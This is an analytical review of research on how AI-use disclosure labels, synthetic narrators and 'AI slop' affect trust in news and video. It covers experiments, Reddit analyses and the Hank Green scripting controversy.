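A detailed disclosure of AI use can lower readers' trust in news. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 readers news articles about politics and lifestyle with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one. The articles also varied in how much AI had contributed. Trust, measured by a questionnaire and by decisions about subscribing, fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, and most often with the detailed one.

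*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports that about two-thirds of the readers nevertheless preferred the detailed version. Most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted to be able to open the details when needed. People evidently value information that makes them more cautious. With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small fall in trust from the one-line version, so it doesn't show that short labels are harmless.

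LeeYouk tested a more elaborate system. Creators could record which tool they had used, why, and on which part of a picture. Viewers could open this record and see how often the creator had disclosed AI use before. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts with still images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then rated the credibility of one example of each kind.

| Picture | Average credibility (out of 5) | Average likelihood of sharing (out of 5) |
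|---|---|---|
| Entirely AI-generated | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Partly AI-generated | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| No AI | 4.27 | 3.40 |

The pictures showed different things, so AI use may not explain the whole difference. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. That is sensible, because viewers should trust a picture of an airstrike less when its creator says it is invented, though they may have good reason to trust the creator more. Of the 15 viewers, 11 said the information in creators' profiles helped them judge a creator's reputation.

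Detailed records can also contain mistakes that a viewer could easily take for careful documentation. LeeYouk asked 15 creators to describe the same three images, and they often chose different techniques for the same image. One creator ticked "audio cleanup" for all three, although none had sound. Three creators attached links to chatbot conversations as evidence for a radar image, but all three links belonged to other tasks.

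Viewers may also think a short label covers more than it does. In LeeYouk's preliminary interviews, one creator of finance and economics posts had used AI to extend pictures to fit the page, but hadn't disclosed it for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. LeeYouk also cites research by Altay and Gilardi that links scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to the same assumption.

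Labels can also affect what people believe about unlabelled material. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk summarises, people used the origin of a picture to judge whether the claim it came with was true. Labels on generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with those images, but also more sceptical of true ones. People also became more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

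### Synthetic presenters against human ones

None of these tests compares a human narrator with a synthetic one. The closest is still the experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, in which visible flaws in synthetic versions from 2023 made a lesson less credible.

Research on writing suggests that AI videos would face some penalty even if they had no flaws. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins varied whether a text was presented as human-written, AI-assisted or entirely AI-written. They found an "AI penalty" for both kinds of AI involvement. Video viewers also hear a voice and may see a face, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for them.

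Viewers can find AI-made explainers engaging. *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a research paper into a short video, with a script the researcher can edit, generated scenes and an AI voiceover. A hundred people recruited online found its videos more engaging than those of two other automatic services, and about as informative. One of those services put slang-filled narration over video game footage, and the other showed the paper's figures on a white background. This result doesn't show that viewers would choose a PaperTok video over one of the researcher talking to a camera.

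### Suspicion in a mixed feed

Trust seems to suffer most when people know that some of what they see is AI-made but can't tell which part. Dibia cites research that calls this the "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalize AI-written material when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. A YouTube feed is such a mixture, so a flat voice becomes a reason to doubt that the narrator is human, and human narrators with flat voices lose trust because others use synthetic ones.

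Dibia's own study measures how often reviewers express such suspicion unprompted. It covers 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored each review for signs that the reviewer suspected AI authorship, and a second model's scores on a sample closely matched. Reviewers expressed this suspicion in only 4.4% of the reviews. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the 35% is based on just 13 of 37 reviews.

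Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. Some had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean generic writing. Comments under videos probably include both kinds of accusation, so some viewers who call a video AI may only have found it boring.

The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. A video channel's overall ratings could likewise hide a suspicious minority among mostly satisfied viewers.

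Suspicion also changes how people watch. In their eye-tracking experiment, Shi and colleagues found that where people looked depended more on whether they thought a clip was real than on whether it was. They suggest that knowing a video may be AI-generated could turn ordinary viewing into a search for errors. However, their participants had been told to look for AI, which is a stronger prompt than vaguely knowing that fakes exist. If the effect carries over to ordinary viewing, honest creators will lose some of their viewers' attention even when those viewers decide the video is genuine.

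### How fakes help people dismiss real footage

The more people know about AI fakes, the easier it is for someone caught on genuine video to claim that it is fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". The person doesn't have to prove the claim, since a little doubt may be enough to avoid consequences. LeeYouk adds that dramatic AI-generated pictures of wars and disasters may lead people to expect more drama, so that genuine footage looks too ordinary to be real.

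LeeYouk presents the liar's dividend as a known risk but doesn't test how often it works. The conditions for it clearly exist. The Reddit users Elmas studied called a third of real posts AI-made, so someone who falsely claimed that real material was AI-made would find a receptive audience.

An overall trust figure can mislead, partly because it doesn't show which videos people have stopped believing. Suppose two people each see 100 videos, 80 genuine and 20 fake, and at first believe all of them. After reading about AI, one person rejects the 20 fakes. The other rejects 20 of the 80 genuine videos and still believes every fake. A survey would record the same fall in trust for both, from 100% to 80%, even though the first person now judges every video correctly and the second judges worse than before.

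### What viewers say about AI slop

Viewers' accounts show that false information is only part of what bothers them. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop", written on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted these by theme, and each could fall under several.

Defects in the videos were the most common theme, with 305 items. Of these, 108 concerned visual faults such as merged bodies, and 92 cruelty or other immoral scenes, often involving animals. Only 39 concerned false or distorted facts, though some were serious. One person's parents had stopped prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. Others complained that AI-generated history videos made it hard to find real history.

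In a smaller group of comments, viewers objected to AI-made material simply because no human had made it. Some agreed with the message of an AI image but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Better graphics or more accurate scripts wouldn't satisfy these viewers.

Many others blamed the platforms. Some had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or deleted ten years of viewing history, but AI-made videos kept appearing. If they watched another one, that didn't mean they approved of it.

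Li and Banks counted 68 items in which people enjoyed the material. People described AI-made videos as funny, cute or so absurd that they never skipped them, and one was pleased to find a video that taught something. Several defended what they liked by saying it wasn't slop. One creator asked why AI should disqualify a work when it is only one tool among several.

The 68 items are about 13% of the sample, but that doesn't mean 13% of viewers enjoy AI-made video. People who like a video have little reason to call it slop, so a search for "AI slop" will miss most of them. The forums also attract people who care enough about the subject to argue about it.

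In another 12 items, people expressed nostalgia for the older internet, including a YouTube where people filmed things they were doing anyway. One person mourned channels from their childhood that had turned to AI. This is among the few pieces of direct evidence that viewers have lost faith in channels they once liked, but it is far too little to estimate how many have.

### Hank Green and the question of authorship

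The clearest case of doubt about a particular creator involves Hank Green, who has made YouTube videos for nearly 20 years and whose channels have about 32 million subscribers. In late July 2026, fans noticed that he said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video. Chatbots often use that phrase, and some fans concluded that he was reading an AI-written script, though nobody suspected that Green himself was synthetic.

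The phrase was weak evidence, since people say it too. In a post on X that he later deleted, Green said it had been a spontaneous reply to a guest. But he also said he had used ChatGPT to research the script and had been under a lot of pressure to finish the video.

Rogelberg reports that he then apologised on Reddit. He wrote that he had relied too heavily on AI to find research papers, and that this had stopped him from finding his own way into a subject. "You need to know that my words are mine," he told his audience. He believed his past words had been his own, but he had been working so fast that his process was no longer clear to him. He paused his personal channel and two daily word puzzles.

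Fans wanted to know how much of the thinking was Green's. They didn't doubt his face or voice, and their complaint didn't depend on any claim in the video being false. Their reaction fits Schilke and Reimann's explanation that AI use makes people question someone's effort and authenticity, though one case can't confirm it. The case also shows that a familiar face doesn't protect a creator from suspicion. Green's long record may even have strengthened the reaction, because his fans knew how he usually talked and expected his own view of a subject.

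His apology doesn't show how many viewers trusted him less. The people who complained were fans who cared enough to analyse a phrase, and they may have been a small part of his audience. Figures for returning viewers before and after the apology would be better evidence about the rest.

### Familiar faces or indifference?

Trust may be moving to creators viewers already know, because viewers can't always tell which unknown channels are AI-made. The Replicant Effect supports this reading, as do the viewers in LeeYouk's study who used creators' disclosure histories. EMARKETER says that trust in new creators is eroding, but the figures it gives with that claim cover the amount of AI slop and people's intentions, not trust in creators.

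The other reading is that most viewers don't mind. AI-narrated channels have large audiences, channels with AI labels still have viewers, and some people like the videos. According to LeeYouk, an earlier experiment found that AI labels made no significant difference to how much people said they would engage with posts.

Most of the evidence for indifference comes from what viewers do, while most of the evidence for distrust comes from what they say. Both could be accurate, since someone may happily listen to a synthetic voice read a recipe but insist on a familiar person for pension advice. Indifference probably describes most entertainment viewing better, while a move towards familiar creators is more plausible for news, health and money, where mistakes do more harm. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a good study could overturn it.

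A familiar presenter can also mislead viewers. The ghost creators' personas were invented, but their channels had an apparently genuine and loyal following of commenters. If trust does move to familiar faces, some of it will go to hired presenters like these.

Four kinds of data would help to decide between the readings.

| Data | If trust is moving to familiar faces | If most viewers don't mind |
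|---|---|---|
| The same people's trust in channels they follow and in unfamiliar ones, measured every few months | The gap widens | The gap stays about the same |
| Return visits after a test in which only a random half of viewers see an AI label | They fall, mainly for unfamiliar channels | They hardly change |
| YouTube's "AI slop" ratings, matched with what each viewer watches afterwards | Viewers who give bad ratings avoid similar channels | They keep watching them |
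| One script read by a known creator, an unknown person and a synthetic voice | Viewers believe the known creator most and doubt both of the others | Viewers believe all three about equally |

YouTube already has much of the information for the third comparison, because it asks some viewers to rate videos and knows what they watch next. It would have to account for its own recommendations, since a viewer can't return to a channel that YouTube has stopped showing them. Outside researchers could run the fourth experiment without YouTube's help. They would need to tell only some participants who or what was reading, because a viewer who doesn't notice a synthetic voice hasn't decided to accept it.
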